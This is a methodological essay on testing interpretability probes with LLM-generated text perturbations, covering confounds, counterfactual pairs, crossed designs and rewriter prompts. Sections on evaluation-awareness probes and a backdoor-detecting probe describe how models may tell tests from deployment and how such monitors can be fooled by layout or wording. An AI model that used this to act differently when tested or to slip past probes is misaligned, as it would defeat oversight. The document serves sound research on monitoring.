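# Using LLM-generated text perturbations to evaluate a model's internal representations

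## What a changed text can show about a model's internal state

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what information those numbers carry. One common method is to change one property of a sentence, such as how polite it is or how sure the speaker sounds, and check whether some quantity inside the model changes. The deliberate change to the text is called a *perturbation*, and it is often made by a second language model, the *rewriter*.

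### Activations, probes and SAE features

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The vector at a given layer and token position is an *activation*. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token sentence produces about 1.3 million numbers.

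Nobody can interpret a model's activations by eye, so researchers use a *probe*, a simple classifier or direction used to detect one concept in the activations. The usual kind multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant to give a score, *w · h + b*. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. A cruder method is to average the activations for each of two groups of texts and subtract one average from the other. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, did this with trivia questions that a model answered in doubtful language and ones that it answered flatly. They call the resulting direction the verbal uncertainty feature.

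A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that re-expresses each activation as a few active units out of many, then rebuilds the activation from them. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total amount of activity, so most units are zero for any given token. Each unit is an *SAE feature*. Nobody picks the concepts in advance, so researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "harmful requests". It is less clear how to check that the name is right. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has no clear criteria for deciding whether a feature captures a concept, and uses pairs of contrasting texts as its own test.

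The *readout* is the final number a researcher derives from the activations for a text, such as a probe score or a feature's activation. The *target concept* is the property the readout supposedly tracks.

### Why a high accuracy leaves the question open

If a probe labels 90% of new texts correctly, the activations contain something that predicts the label, but we don't yet know what it is. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a hypothetical probe that names each word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy but may reflect the word's identity rather than its grammar. Most words have one usual category, so a lookup table from words to categories would also do well.

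In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to predict the grammatical gender of a Spanish noun from the model's vector for the whole sentence. The probes were more than 90% accurate, but accuracy fell to around 60%, close to chance, when the researchers added copies of the test sentences with the noun's gender flipped. Context probably explains much of the drop. In a sentence about someone giving birth to six babies, the noun is almost certain to be feminine, so a probe can predict its gender from the rest of the sentence. If the noun is changed so that a man gives birth, the rest of the sentence still suggests a feminine noun.

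Testing probes on text from new sources can expose the same weakness. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict the proficiency of language learners. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes' agreement with the true grades was 0.587 when the test texts resembled the training texts and 0.379 when they did not. Their lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper's explanation is that the probes had overfitted to properties that correlated with the grades, such as language and topic.

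A property that varies with the target concept in this way, and could explain the readout's response, is a *confound*. Vocabulary is the most persistent one. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for four abstract concepts, including ambition and envy. For ambition, a probe on Llama-3-8B reached 87% before the model had done any processing. It used only the average of the stored vectors for the individual words, with no information about word order or context. A probe on the last token at the top layer reached 92%. Averaging failed on longer stories, where the last-token probe still rose and fell with the concept, but on the short texts word choice alone was enough to predict most of the labels. The paper's control tasks, which retrain the probe on scrambled data, showed no problem, but they could not have detected this one. Scrambling the labels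 tests whether the probe finds a pattern that isn't there. It can't identify which property of the texts produced a real pattern like this one.

*Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. Interpreting SAE features also requires a control. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, note that researchers often find "reasoning" features by comparing worked solutions with bare answers. Worked solutions also use "Wait", "But" and "Let" a lot, so a feature that responds to any of those words will look like a reasoning feature.

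### Counterfactual pairs and the two tests

The flipped Spanish sentences are one half of a *counterfactual pair*: two texts meant to differ only in the target concept. The gain over ordinary labelled data comes from the arithmetic. Averaging the readout over whatever confident texts a collection happens to hold, and subtracting the average over its hedged texts, mixes in every other difference between the two groups, from subject matter to length. With pairs, one computes

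effect = average over pairs of (readout of the original − readout of the rewrite)

and everything that the two members of a pair share cancels out. Amini and colleagues found that paired estimates of this kind agreed closely between two Spanish corpora, while the unpaired ones shifted more with the choice of corpus.

A changed text can be used in two kinds of test. A *sensitivity test* changes the concept and checks whether the readout moves in a stated direction. An *invariance test* changes the wording but keeps the concept, and checks whether the readout stays the same. Both have a precedent in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, though CheckList examines a model's predictions rather than a readout.

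A readout can pass a sensitivity test because it tracks the concept or because it tracks something else that the rewrite altered. If it fails, either the rewrite did not change the concept in the text or the readout did not detect the change. Failure does not show that the model lacks the concept, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Passing an invariance test shows that the readout is unaffected by the particular rewordings the researcher tried. Failing one shows that it responds to something besides the concept, unless the new wording accidentally changed the concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ran a version of this test on SAE features by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then counting how often the feature responded. They call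 the result "sensitivity", but this is an invariance test in the sense used here because the concept stays fixed. Of 1,347 features with near-top interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. So a feature can have a sensible label and still not respond to most of the texts that the label covers.

Neither test is worth much alone. A broken readout that always returned the same number would pass every invariance test ever written.

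### An invented example: the bridge

The example that follows is invented, numbers included, and it will recur. Imagine a probe which, according to its makers, tracks how certain a speaker sounds. Higher scores mean more certainty. They collect confident sentences and ask a rewriter to hedge each one. A typical pair is:

- "The bridge opened in 1932"
- "The bridge probably opened in 1932, though I am not sure"

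The confident originals score 2.1 on average and the hedged rewrites 0.6. The drop of 1.5 is in the predicted direction, and the probe has passed a sensitivity test.

The rewrite differs from the original in more than certainty. It has eleven words instead of five, and it adds a first-person speaker, a negation and a second clause. These bring in different vocabulary, so the average word may be rarer or more common than before. Its fluency may also differ, since a bare statement of fact and a chatty aside are not equally natural in written English. A machine also wrote all of the low-scoring texts and none of the high-scoring ones, so a probe that responded only to the rewriter's style would produce the same gap. More than one of these explanations could be true at once. For example, certainty could account for 0.9 of the total fall of 1.5 and length for the other 0.6, and we could not tell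 from the two averages.

Some of the rival explanations are easy to test in principle. "It was in the year 1932 that the bridge first opened" is also eleven words long and sounds as sure as the original. A score near 2.1 would count against length alone as the explanation, while a drop to 0.6 would count against certainty. The effect of the hedging words themselves is harder to rule out. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) faced the same problem when testing whether its confidence directions merely captured words like "maybe" and "perhaps". Another model checked the answers in the study's data, which were mostly a few tokens long, and found no hedging language in any of them. The bridge experiment can't use this check because it changes certainty by adding hedges.

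### The four premises

Getting from "the score fell by 1.5" to "the probe tracks how certain a speaker sounds" takes four premises.

1. The concept changed.
2. Nothing else relevant changed.
3. The readout was measured soundly.
4. The tested texts represent the texts that the claim is about.

It is obvious that the concept changed in the bridge example, but much less obvious for ten thousand machine-made pairs. In the Spanish study, a rule-based program produced the flipped sentences, and a native speaker who checked 100 of them found 73 correct. Failed edits make a true effect look smaller. If a quarter of the hedged rewrites still sounded fully confident and kept their original scores, a real fall of 2.0 would show up as an average fall of 1.5.

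In the second premise, a change is "relevant" if the readout responds to it. Any edit makes some *off-target change*, an alteration to something besides the target concept, and usually nobody knows in advance whether the readout will respond to it. *Compared to What?* (2026) raises this problem for bias benchmarks, which compare a model's answers to prompts that differ only in, say, a person's gender, and tacitly attribute any difference in the answers to gender. A model's answers also change under harmless paraphrase, so the size of that change is the natural baseline. Without it, we can't tell whether a gap of 1.5 is large. Each rival explanation of the bridge result is a way this premise could be false.

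Sound measurement depends on the choice of layer, token position and method for reducing many activations to one number. These choices can decide the result. With the same model, texts and layer, averaging over all tokens gave Abdelwahab and colleagues 87%, while using only the last token gave about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Sentences about the opening dates of bridges cover only a few of the ways people sound sure or unsure, so a probe that works on them may be useless on a doctor's letter. Ji and colleagues' result for a related concept is somewhat reassuring, since the direction they took from one set of trivia questions also worked on two others. However, all three sets consist of short factual questions, so the result provides little evidence about longer or more personal writing.

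### Readable is not the same as used

If all four premises hold, certainty in the text changes the readout. This is a good causal claim, but it covers only the text's effect on the activations, not whether those activations affect the model's output.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an activation can contain information the model doesn't use. A probe will detect information left over from earlier processing even if no later layer reads it. If making the text more hedged changes both the probe score and the model's replies, that still doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the hedge may affect the score and the replies by separate routes. Showing use requires intervening on the activations themselves, such as by erasing the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes.

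Whether a model uses the information that can be read from its internal state matters more for some purposes than for others. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected, almost without error, when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave. That kind of alarm only needs the information to be readable, but someone who wants to explain why a model gave a particular answer needs to know that the model used it.

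### Why language models took over the rewriting

Before language models could write usable variants, researchers mostly relied on templates and hand edits. A template is a sentence with a slot for the word being varied, so replacing "he" with "she" changes nothing else. Amini and colleagues credit templates with this control but object that they cover a narrow set of sentence structures. When Amini and colleagues estimated the effect of gender from template sentences and from natural ones, the two estimates had little in common. Hand edits can be as varied as the editor likes, but someone has to write each one.

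A rule-based program can change grammatical gender, but no comparable rule can make an unambitious sentence ambitious or a confident speaker doubtful. A language model can attempt such changes thousands of times at little cost. Abdelwahab and colleagues produced between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of their concepts, in contexts ranging from sport to politics.

Using an LLM to rewrite text weakens the second premise, that everything else stays fixed. A template guarantees this by construction, while a rewriter is only instructed to do it. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), which uses machine-altered transcripts of companies' calls with investors, even carefully written prompts could yield text with references to unrelated firms and stray figures. Other unintended changes are harder to spot. In one of the ambition pairs from Abdelwahab and colleagues, Jake confidently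 announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. The two texts differ in ambition, but also in the speaker's name and apparent gender, the verbs, and the presence of a number and a deadline. Abdelwahab and colleagues had told the generator to copy the sentence structure of a shared example sentence. They looked over several samples to see that it did, but did not check systematically, and they concede that subtle patterns may still reveal the label.

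## Deciding what should change and what should stay fixed

In the ambition pair, Jake and Sarah differ in more than ambition, and someone has to decide which of the other differences spoil the comparison. The two texts should use the same name, but they can't keep the same verbs, since a writer can hardly make Jake sound ambitious without choosing ambitious words. It therefore helps to write down the quantity the pairs should estimate before prompting a rewriter.

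### The quantity to be estimated

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define this quantity for reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's responses. With a readout in place of the reward, it becomes

effect = E[s(Y(1)) − s(Y(0))]

Here *s* is the readout, *Y(1)* is a text as it would read with the target concept present, and *Y(0)* is the same text with the concept absent. *E* is the average over all the texts the claim is about. In the invented bridge example, the concept is certainty, so *Y(1)* is "The bridge opened in 1932", *Y(0)* is its hedged version, and the difference between their readouts averages 1.5.

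A real text exists in only one of the two versions being compared, so the rewriter has to produce the other. Reber and colleagues point out that collecting more unpaired texts can't replace this step. If negative reviews contain more typos, a model that responds only to typos will appear to respond to sentiment, no matter how many reviews are collected.

The average can hide variation between pairs. A mean fall of 1.5 fits a probe whose score drops by 1.5 on every sentence, but also one whose score drops by 3 on half of them and does not change on the rest. The second probe may be responding to a single kind of hedge. This is a reason to keep the difference for each pair, which *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls the individual causal concept effect.

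The choice of starting texts also matters. Hedging confident sentences gives the effect for texts that already had the concept (the "effect on the treated"), and making doubtful sentences confident gives the effect for texts that lacked it. Reber and colleagues see no general reason for the two effects to be equal, and found that they can differ substantially. The overall effect is their average, weighted by each group's share of the texts. If the probe's score falls by an average of 1.5 for 800 confident sentences and rises by an average of 0.5 for 200 doubtful ones, the overall effect is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3. The makers of the bridge probe hedged only confident sentences, so they measured the first effect but not the second.

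The formula doesn't fully specify the concept, because the instruction to the rewriter partly defines it. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" are requests for different changes. If we tell a rewriter to make the bridge sentence "less certain", it may return "The bridge opened around 1932", which is vaguer about the date, though the speaker could be entirely sure of it. A better instruction would be "Make the speaker sound less sure that the statement is true".

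### When a concept brings other features with it

The hedged bridge sentence is six words longer than the original. Is the extra length part of what the experiment should measure, or a nuisance to remove?

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon et al., 2023) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The rewriter should hold fixed any features that influence both the target concept and the outcome. For example, if the concept is hedging and the outcome is a probe's output, subject matter can influence both, because people are less sure about next month's weather than about the dates of bridges, and the probe might respond to weather words. Other features, called *mediators*, are consequences of the concept, such as the extra words that hedging adds. The rewriter can either change these or hold them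 fixed, depending on which effect the pairs should measure. Letting them change freely measures the concept's *total effect*, while telling the rewriter to hold them fixed measures the *direct effect*, the part that doesn't pass through the mediators.

Toker and colleagues built datasets in which the total effect has an exact meaning. For tasks such as screening CVs, they wrote down a causal graph and equations that compute each concept from its causes and random noise. To change one concept, their program gives it a new value and recalculates everything downstream while keeping the noise fixed. A language model then writes the text from the new list of concepts, using the same template and author persona, with random sampling switched off. The two texts therefore differ in the changed concept and in whatever follows from it in the graph. The pairs capture the whole effect only if the graph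 is complete. If the researchers forgot an arrow from certainty to length, for example, the pairs would leave out that part of the effect.

For the bridge probe we can get an effect at fixed length by padding the confident sentence. Suppose that confident sentences of eleven words, such as "It was in the year 1932 that the bridge first opened", score 1.6 on average. The total effect is still 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5. The effect at eleven words is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and the remaining 0.5 comes from the padding. Strictly, it comes from everything the padding changed, which includes a rather stiff sentence structure. (How length gets into a readout in the first place is a matter for the section on length and word frequency.)

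I would call the fixed-length effect the right one for this probe's advertised use.

 

If the probe's readout rises with length, a long-winded expert with no doubts would score as hesitant. The total effect of hedging, including any added length, shows whether the readout moves when people hedge in their usual way. That may be enough for someone who will only run the probe on texts like the test pairs.

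Fixing too many other features can leave the rewriter almost no way to change the one being tested. Suppose we want a less certain version of a sentence but forbid the rewriter to add a first-person speaker. It can't use "I am not sure", but it can still use "probably". If we also require the same vocabulary in both versions, it can't use "probably" either, and about all that's left is "The bridge opened in 1932?" A probe that ignored question marks would show no effect on such pairs. We might then conclude that it doesn't track certainty, even though the pairs tested almost no other way of sounding uncertain.

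In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) formalise this problem by distinguishing two effects that an attribute of a text can have on readers. The natural effect includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the attribute. For example, funny film scripts also tend to be optimistic, so the natural effect of humour includes some effect of optimism, whether or not the humour caused the optimism. The isolated effect is the effect of the attribute when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it.

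That is possible only under a condition called *overlap*:

0 < P(concept present | rest of the text) < 1

Overlap requires that the concept could be either present or absent, whatever the rest of the text looks like. If "the rest" includes the words "probably" and "I am not sure", the condition fails for certainty, because those words already settle how sure the speaker sounds. Near-failures also cause problems. One version of Lin and colleagues' estimator weights each text by one over the probability of its concept value given the rest, so a text with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, and a few unusual texts can determine the result. They consider overlap a reasonable assumption in practice, since any numerical summary of the rest leaves something out. But they also find that a more detailed summary predicts readers' reactions better but comes closer to violating overlap.

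One way to check whether a feature can be held fixed is to try to write a natural text that has the feature but the opposite value of the concept. When the concept is hedging, the opposite is a text that sounds sure. "I know the bridge opened in 1932" has a first-person speaker and sounds sure. "There is no doubt that the bridge opened in 1932" has a negation and sounds even surer. Both features can therefore be held fixed while the hedging changes. The attempt fails for "probably", so that word has to count as part of the hedge.

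### Crossing the concept with the suspected confound

Those confident sentences with negations and extra words are the start of a *crossed design*, in which the concept and a suspected confound vary independently. With two values of each there are four cells. For the bridge probe, still with invented scores, they might be:

| | Five words | Eleven words |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Hedged | 1.3 | 0.6 |

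"Perhaps it opened in 1932" would belong in the cell for short hedged sentences. The effect of certainty is 0.8 at five words and 1.0 at eleven, for an average of 0.9. The original experiment used only the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, which differ in both length and certainty. The share of the effect due to length has no single value because it depends on which property changes first. Lengthening first and hedging second splits the total of 1.5 into 0.5 for length and 1.0 for certainty, while the reverse order gives 0.7 for length and 0.8 for certainty.

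*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied a crossed design to a probe for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, or "deployment". Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish questions in standard test sets, called benchmarks, from messages that people sent to chatbots. But benchmark questions have a rigid layout, often with four lettered options, and chat messages rarely do, so a probe could separate the two groups by layout alone.

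Devbunova therefore crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual). Existing datasets supplied three of the four combinations. For the fourth, DeepSeek-V3 sorted real user requests by the kind of reasoning they required and rewrote the suitable ones as benchmark questions. Its instructions were to keep the task and not to mention a test. The probes were linear classifiers (logistic regressions) on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

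Length had to be controlled first, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the user messages only 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew the same number of user messages for each bin, which left 1,076 texts of closely matched length in each group. This *histogram matching* covered only those two groups. The rewritten requests were still slightly longer, and the casual evaluation texts were shorter.

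The standard probe trained on benchmark questions against casual user messages, while the crossed probe trained on all four cells. The percentages are the share of texts that each probe called "evaluation" at layer 24:

| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (exam-style questions) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | MuTual (first line of each dialogue) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
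| Deployment, casual | ShareGPT (first message to a chatbot) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified 94.5% of the reformatted user requests as "evaluation", and the figure hardly varied between layers. When DeepSeek-V3 instead made the requests formal and impersonal but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. So the probe was responding to layout, not formal tone.

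This is good evidence that the standard probe doesn't detect context separately from format. It is less clear that the probe was wrong in each of those cases. Devbunova defines context as the underlying intent, which the text doesn't state, and a person who received a question with four lettered options would reasonably suspect a test. Layout may be part of what marks a text as an evaluation, roughly as the word "probably" is part of how a text expresses doubt. If so, holding layout fixed removes part of the concept. Researchers can use the crossed design to show that a probe follows layout, but they still have to decide whether layout belongs to the concept.

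In its rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in the answer as well as the question. With those answers left in, the standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation", compared with 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers. This is probably because the probe used the last token, and benchmark questions normally end before the answer. Off-target changes are usually discussed as a source of false positives, but here one made a real effect look smaller.

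### What the crossed probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes from the crossed probe's 7.2% that a probe can learn the underlying concept once training separates format from context. The design doesn't establish this, because every deployment text began as a ShareGPT message and every evaluation text came from another source. Also, only one of the four cells was machine-rewritten, so among the texts in benchmark format, a probe could tell deployment from evaluation by detecting DeepSeek-V3's prose. Among the casual texts, it could do so by telling requests to a chatbot from lines of dialogue.

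A linear probe can easily combine two such shortcuts. If the activations in each of the four cells form a tight cluster, and the clusters' centres don't all lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate any two clusters from the other two, whether or not the grouping means anything. A simple control is to train a probe to separate benchmark-format evaluation and casual deployment from the remaining two cells, a grouping that matches no sensible concept. If this probe still scored above 90%, the crossed probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that it had found evaluation context.

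The MuTual cell gives more reason for suspicion. Its texts are opening lines of conversations, without the question that made the dataset a test. Devbunova calls the cell an approximation, and such lines seem to contain little that would indicate an evaluation. Yet the crossed probe labelled 100% of them "evaluation". We'd expect perfect accuracy on such texts from a probe that detects their source.

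The test texts couldn't reveal this, since they were a random fifth of the same datasets. Devbunova also tried the probe on 920 prompts from two unseen safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and it classified none of them as "evaluation". This result is consistent with source recognition, but also with the more charitable explanation that these prompts look like ordinary (if harmful) requests and the model has no reason to treat them as tests. Either way, the probe's success has not carried over to a new source.

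A better design would use every source in every condition. The same rewriter could produce a casual and a benchmark version of each ShareGPT request and MMLU question, and each version could appear once after an announcement of a test and once after an announcement of ordinary use. Source, format and the rewriter's style would then be equally common after both announcements. Training on the texts from one source and testing on those from the other would check whether the result holds across sources.

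*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that uses the central part of this design. The experiment wraps several evaluation and deployment framings around byte-identical task text, so the task cannot explain any difference between the resulting directions. The wording of the announcement could still explain a difference, and different framings gave noticeably different directions. The section on choosing the number of wordings discusses this problem. Such a probe learns how a model responds when a prompt announces a test, which may differ from how it responds when it must infer the test from context.

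### Pairs that are only said to match

Many studies don't do this crossing and just state that their pairs match. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probe from 16 pairs of short prompts from Hua and colleagues. One pair is "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Heidari and colleagues describe the pairs as matched in style, length and topic, and think this makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features, but they report no check of the matching.

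*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) prints all 16 pairs, so readers can check them. Half the pairs differ in word count, but never by more than two words. The vocabulary is less balanced. The word "real" appears in eight of the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts, and three more deployment prompts have "genuine", "authentic" or "actual". Pairing does not remove a difference that runs the same way across pairs, so the resulting direction may partly track whether a text emphasizes that something is real.

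Heidari and colleagues tested whether the direction separates questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real chatbot conversations. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a readout ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Each of the six models exceeded 0.7 at its best layer. Random directions stayed near 0.5, so an arbitrary direction would not produce this separation. However, Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of test texts also differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the matched pairs keep such features out of the direction, but this depends on the matching, which was not checked.

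One of their own results counts against that defence. For Nemotron3-49B, with the readout averaged over all tokens, the AUROC in the middle layers was about 0.3, so the direction separated the groups but ranked them in the wrong order. The cut-off that Heidari and colleagues had set using two other benchmarks also gave reversed results on MASK. A readout of evaluation context should put all three benchmarks on the same side of ordinary conversation.

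Donnelly and colleagues also found poor transfer. They trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, then used the direction from the 16 pairs to predict the symbol. Just before the model began its reasoning, the median AUROC over four datasets was 0.485. The AUROC was 0.931 on one dataset, but the opening word of that dataset's prompts alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. These results don't show that "real" caused the poor transfer, since a direction can fail to transfer for many reasons.

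Crossing the word "real" with the type of listener would test that suspicion directly, and it needs only two more kinds of prompt, "You are talking to a real evaluator:" and "You are talking to a user:". A readout that tracks evaluation should group the first with the evaluation prompts and the second with the deployment prompts, while one that tracks the word "real" should do the reverse.

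## Generating the texts and discarding failed edits

Writing text pairs by hand is practical for a small test but slow and expensive for a thousand pairs. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Kaushik and colleagues that editing and checking a single text takes four to five minutes and costs about $0.80. At that rate, a thousand texts would take roughly 75 hours. Most researchers therefore automate the work, and their methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

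The survey's definition of a counterfactual isn't quite what a probe test needs. It describes the smallest edit that changes a classifier's decision:

minimise dist(x, x̃) subject to f(x̃) = y′

Here *x* is the original text, *x̃* the rewrite, *f* the classifier and *y′* the label that the rewrite should receive. The formula has no term for a concept. It doesn't need one if the aim is to explain why *f* gave its label, but to test the certainty probe, the rewrite has to change how sure the speaker sounds, regardless of how a classifier labels it.

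### Rules applied to natural sentences

Amini and colleagues made the flipped Spanish sentences with a rule-based program that uses each sentence's dependency tree, a diagram linking each word to the word it grammatically depends on. The program finds a noun in the tree, swaps it for its counterpart of the other gender or number, and changes the words that must agree with it. For example, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The "el" before "código" stays the same because it belongs to a different noun.

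This method leaves unchanged every word that doesn't have to agree with the noun. For gender, it handles only animate nouns, since a word like "puente" (bridge) has no counterpart of the other gender. The success rate was 76% for gender and 70% for number. The overall rate of 73% has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 82%, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 18% to 36%.

A comparable rule for certainty would insert "probably" before the main verb, as in "The bridge probably opened in 1932," which keeps all five original words. However, every pair would differ by the same word, so a probe that detected only "probably" would pass as easily as one that tracked certainty. A longer list of hedges would help, but a simple rule can't match each sentence with a suitable hedge.

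### Asking a language model for the rewrite

A language model can choose a suitable hedge. With direct rewriting, the researcher sends one prompt per text and takes what comes back, so only the instruction holds anything fixed. The survey lists the rules that earlier projects gave to human editors: change as little as possible, keep the text fluent, vary the edits, and follow any rules specific to the task. For the invented bridge example, they might become:

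> - Rewrite the sentence so the speaker sounds less sure it is true.
> - Express the doubt with [TYPE OF HEDGE].
> - Keep every name, number, date and place as written, and do not make the claim itself vaguer.
> - Give no reason for the doubt and add no other information.
> - Keep the remaining words and their order unless the grammar forces a change.
> - Add at most three words.
> - If this is impossible, return only SKIP. Otherwise return only the rewritten sentence.

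The opening line asks for doubt rather than imprecision, as the last section recommended.

A program fills in the type of hedge for each pair by cycling through a list that includes adverbs ("probably"), modal verbs ("may have opened") and first-person phrases ("I think"). Otherwise, the rewriter would probably repeat the same few hedges. The program also records the type used in each pair, so the makers of the probe can compare types later.

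Keeping the names and numbers prevents the rewriter from accidentally changing the date, and the ban on vagueness rules out "around 1932". The ban on reasons rules out "The bridge probably opened in 1932, but the records are incomplete", which introduces records as a new topic. Keeping the other words unchanged leaves less room for the rewriter's own style. The three-word limit reduces the difference in length but doesn't eliminate it.

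The SKIP option makes failures visible by letting the rewriter decline an edit that can't be made. For example, "Close the bridge!" is neither true nor false, so it can't be rewritten to sound less sure that it is true. Without SKIP, the rewriter would still return something.

### Three automatic measures

Researchers usually judge rewrites by whether a classifier's label changed, how similar the two texts are, and how much of the text changed. The *label-flip rate*, as Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, define it, is

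LFR = (1/N) Σ 1[M(xᵢ) ≠ M(x̃ᵢ)]

where *M* is the classifier, *N* is the number of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A stricter measure, *validity*, counts only rewrites that receive the intended label. The two can differ when there are more than two labels. If a rewriter tries to turn a sports story into business news and the classifier calls the result science, the label has flipped but the rewrite isn't valid.

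*Embedding similarity* uses another network to turn each text into a single vector *e(x)*, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(x, x̃) = e(x) · e(x̃) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x̃)‖)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

*Edit size* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, written *d*, as a percentage of the longer text. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, compute it as

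edit size = 100 × d(x, x̃) / max(|x|, |x̃|)

The original bridge rewrite has an edit size of 55%, since six of its eleven words are added. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" has an edit size of 17%. But neither edit size nor embedding similarity shows whether the right thing changed. "The bridge opened in 1923" changes the date and leaves the certainty alone, yet its edit size is only 20% and its embedding similarity would probably be high too.

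### Rewriting until the label flips

A single prompt often fails to change the label. Wang and colleagues tested direct rewriting (under the name FIZLE) with three rewriters, using the older language model BERT as the classifier. On film reviews, the flip rate ranged from 58.5% with OLMo2-7B to 92.4% with Llama-3.3-70B. On news stories, which have four possible topics, it ranged from 16.4% to 41.6%. Recurring problems in the single-prompt methods they tested included rewrites that changed only some mentions of a name and edits that didn't suit the context.

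Their own method, iFlip, puts the rewriter in a loop:

1. The rewriter produces a first version.
2. The classifier labels it, and the loop stops if the label is the intended one.
3. Otherwise the rewriter receives its failed version with some feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the label, or a critique written by the rewriter. With Qwen3-32B on news stories, combining all three raised the flip rate from 16.4% to 97.5%, but similarity to the original fell from 0.864 to 0.465. Wang and colleagues report an average 78.8% gain in flips and 4.95% loss of similarity across all settings, so similarity fell much more here than it did on average.

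Most of the gain over a single prompt seems to come from retrying. With OLMo2-7B on news stories, the single prompt had a flip rate of 30.8%, while the loop without feedback reached 74.2%. Feedback that pointed to randomly chosen words gave 79.4%, and the best genuine feedback gave 80.2%.

So the loop mainly searches for a text that changes the classifier's label, and it doesn't hold any more of the text's other properties fixed than the single prompt did. Wang and colleagues report that rewriters often rephrased whole sentences even when the feedback pointed to particular words. They also found that stopping at the first success helps the rewrites work on other classifiers, because further rounds overfit them to the classifier in the loop.

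### Decoding an edited representation

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, edit a model's vector for a text first, then look for a text that would produce the edited vector:

x̃ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(x)))

In their experiments, an encoder (*enc*) turns a short biography into one vector. The edit *f* shifts the vectors of men's biographies until their mean and covariance match those of women's, or the reverse. A separately trained network then turns the edited vector back into text. It can't do this exactly, so it produces a draft, encodes it, compares the draft's vector with the edited one and corrects the text, over 20 rounds.

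The method tries to keep the rest of the vector fixed, but it doesn't try to keep any particular words. It does change the concept. Readers took 86% of the originally male biographies to describe women after the edit, compared with 10% before. But it also changes many other details. One biography described a Florida lawyer who handled "a variety of different issues" and had won an award for 2017–2018. In the edited version, the award was from 2016 and her specialities included bankruptcy and family law. In doctors' biographies, the edit from male to female often replaced "Dr." with "Ms".

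Decoding alone causes some of the damage. When Avitan and colleagues decoded vectors they had not edited, the resulting texts still had altered numbers and places. A classifier trained to predict professions from these reconstructions was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the originals. The fair comparison is therefore between decoded texts with and without the edit, which Avitan and colleagues used to measure changes in vocabulary.

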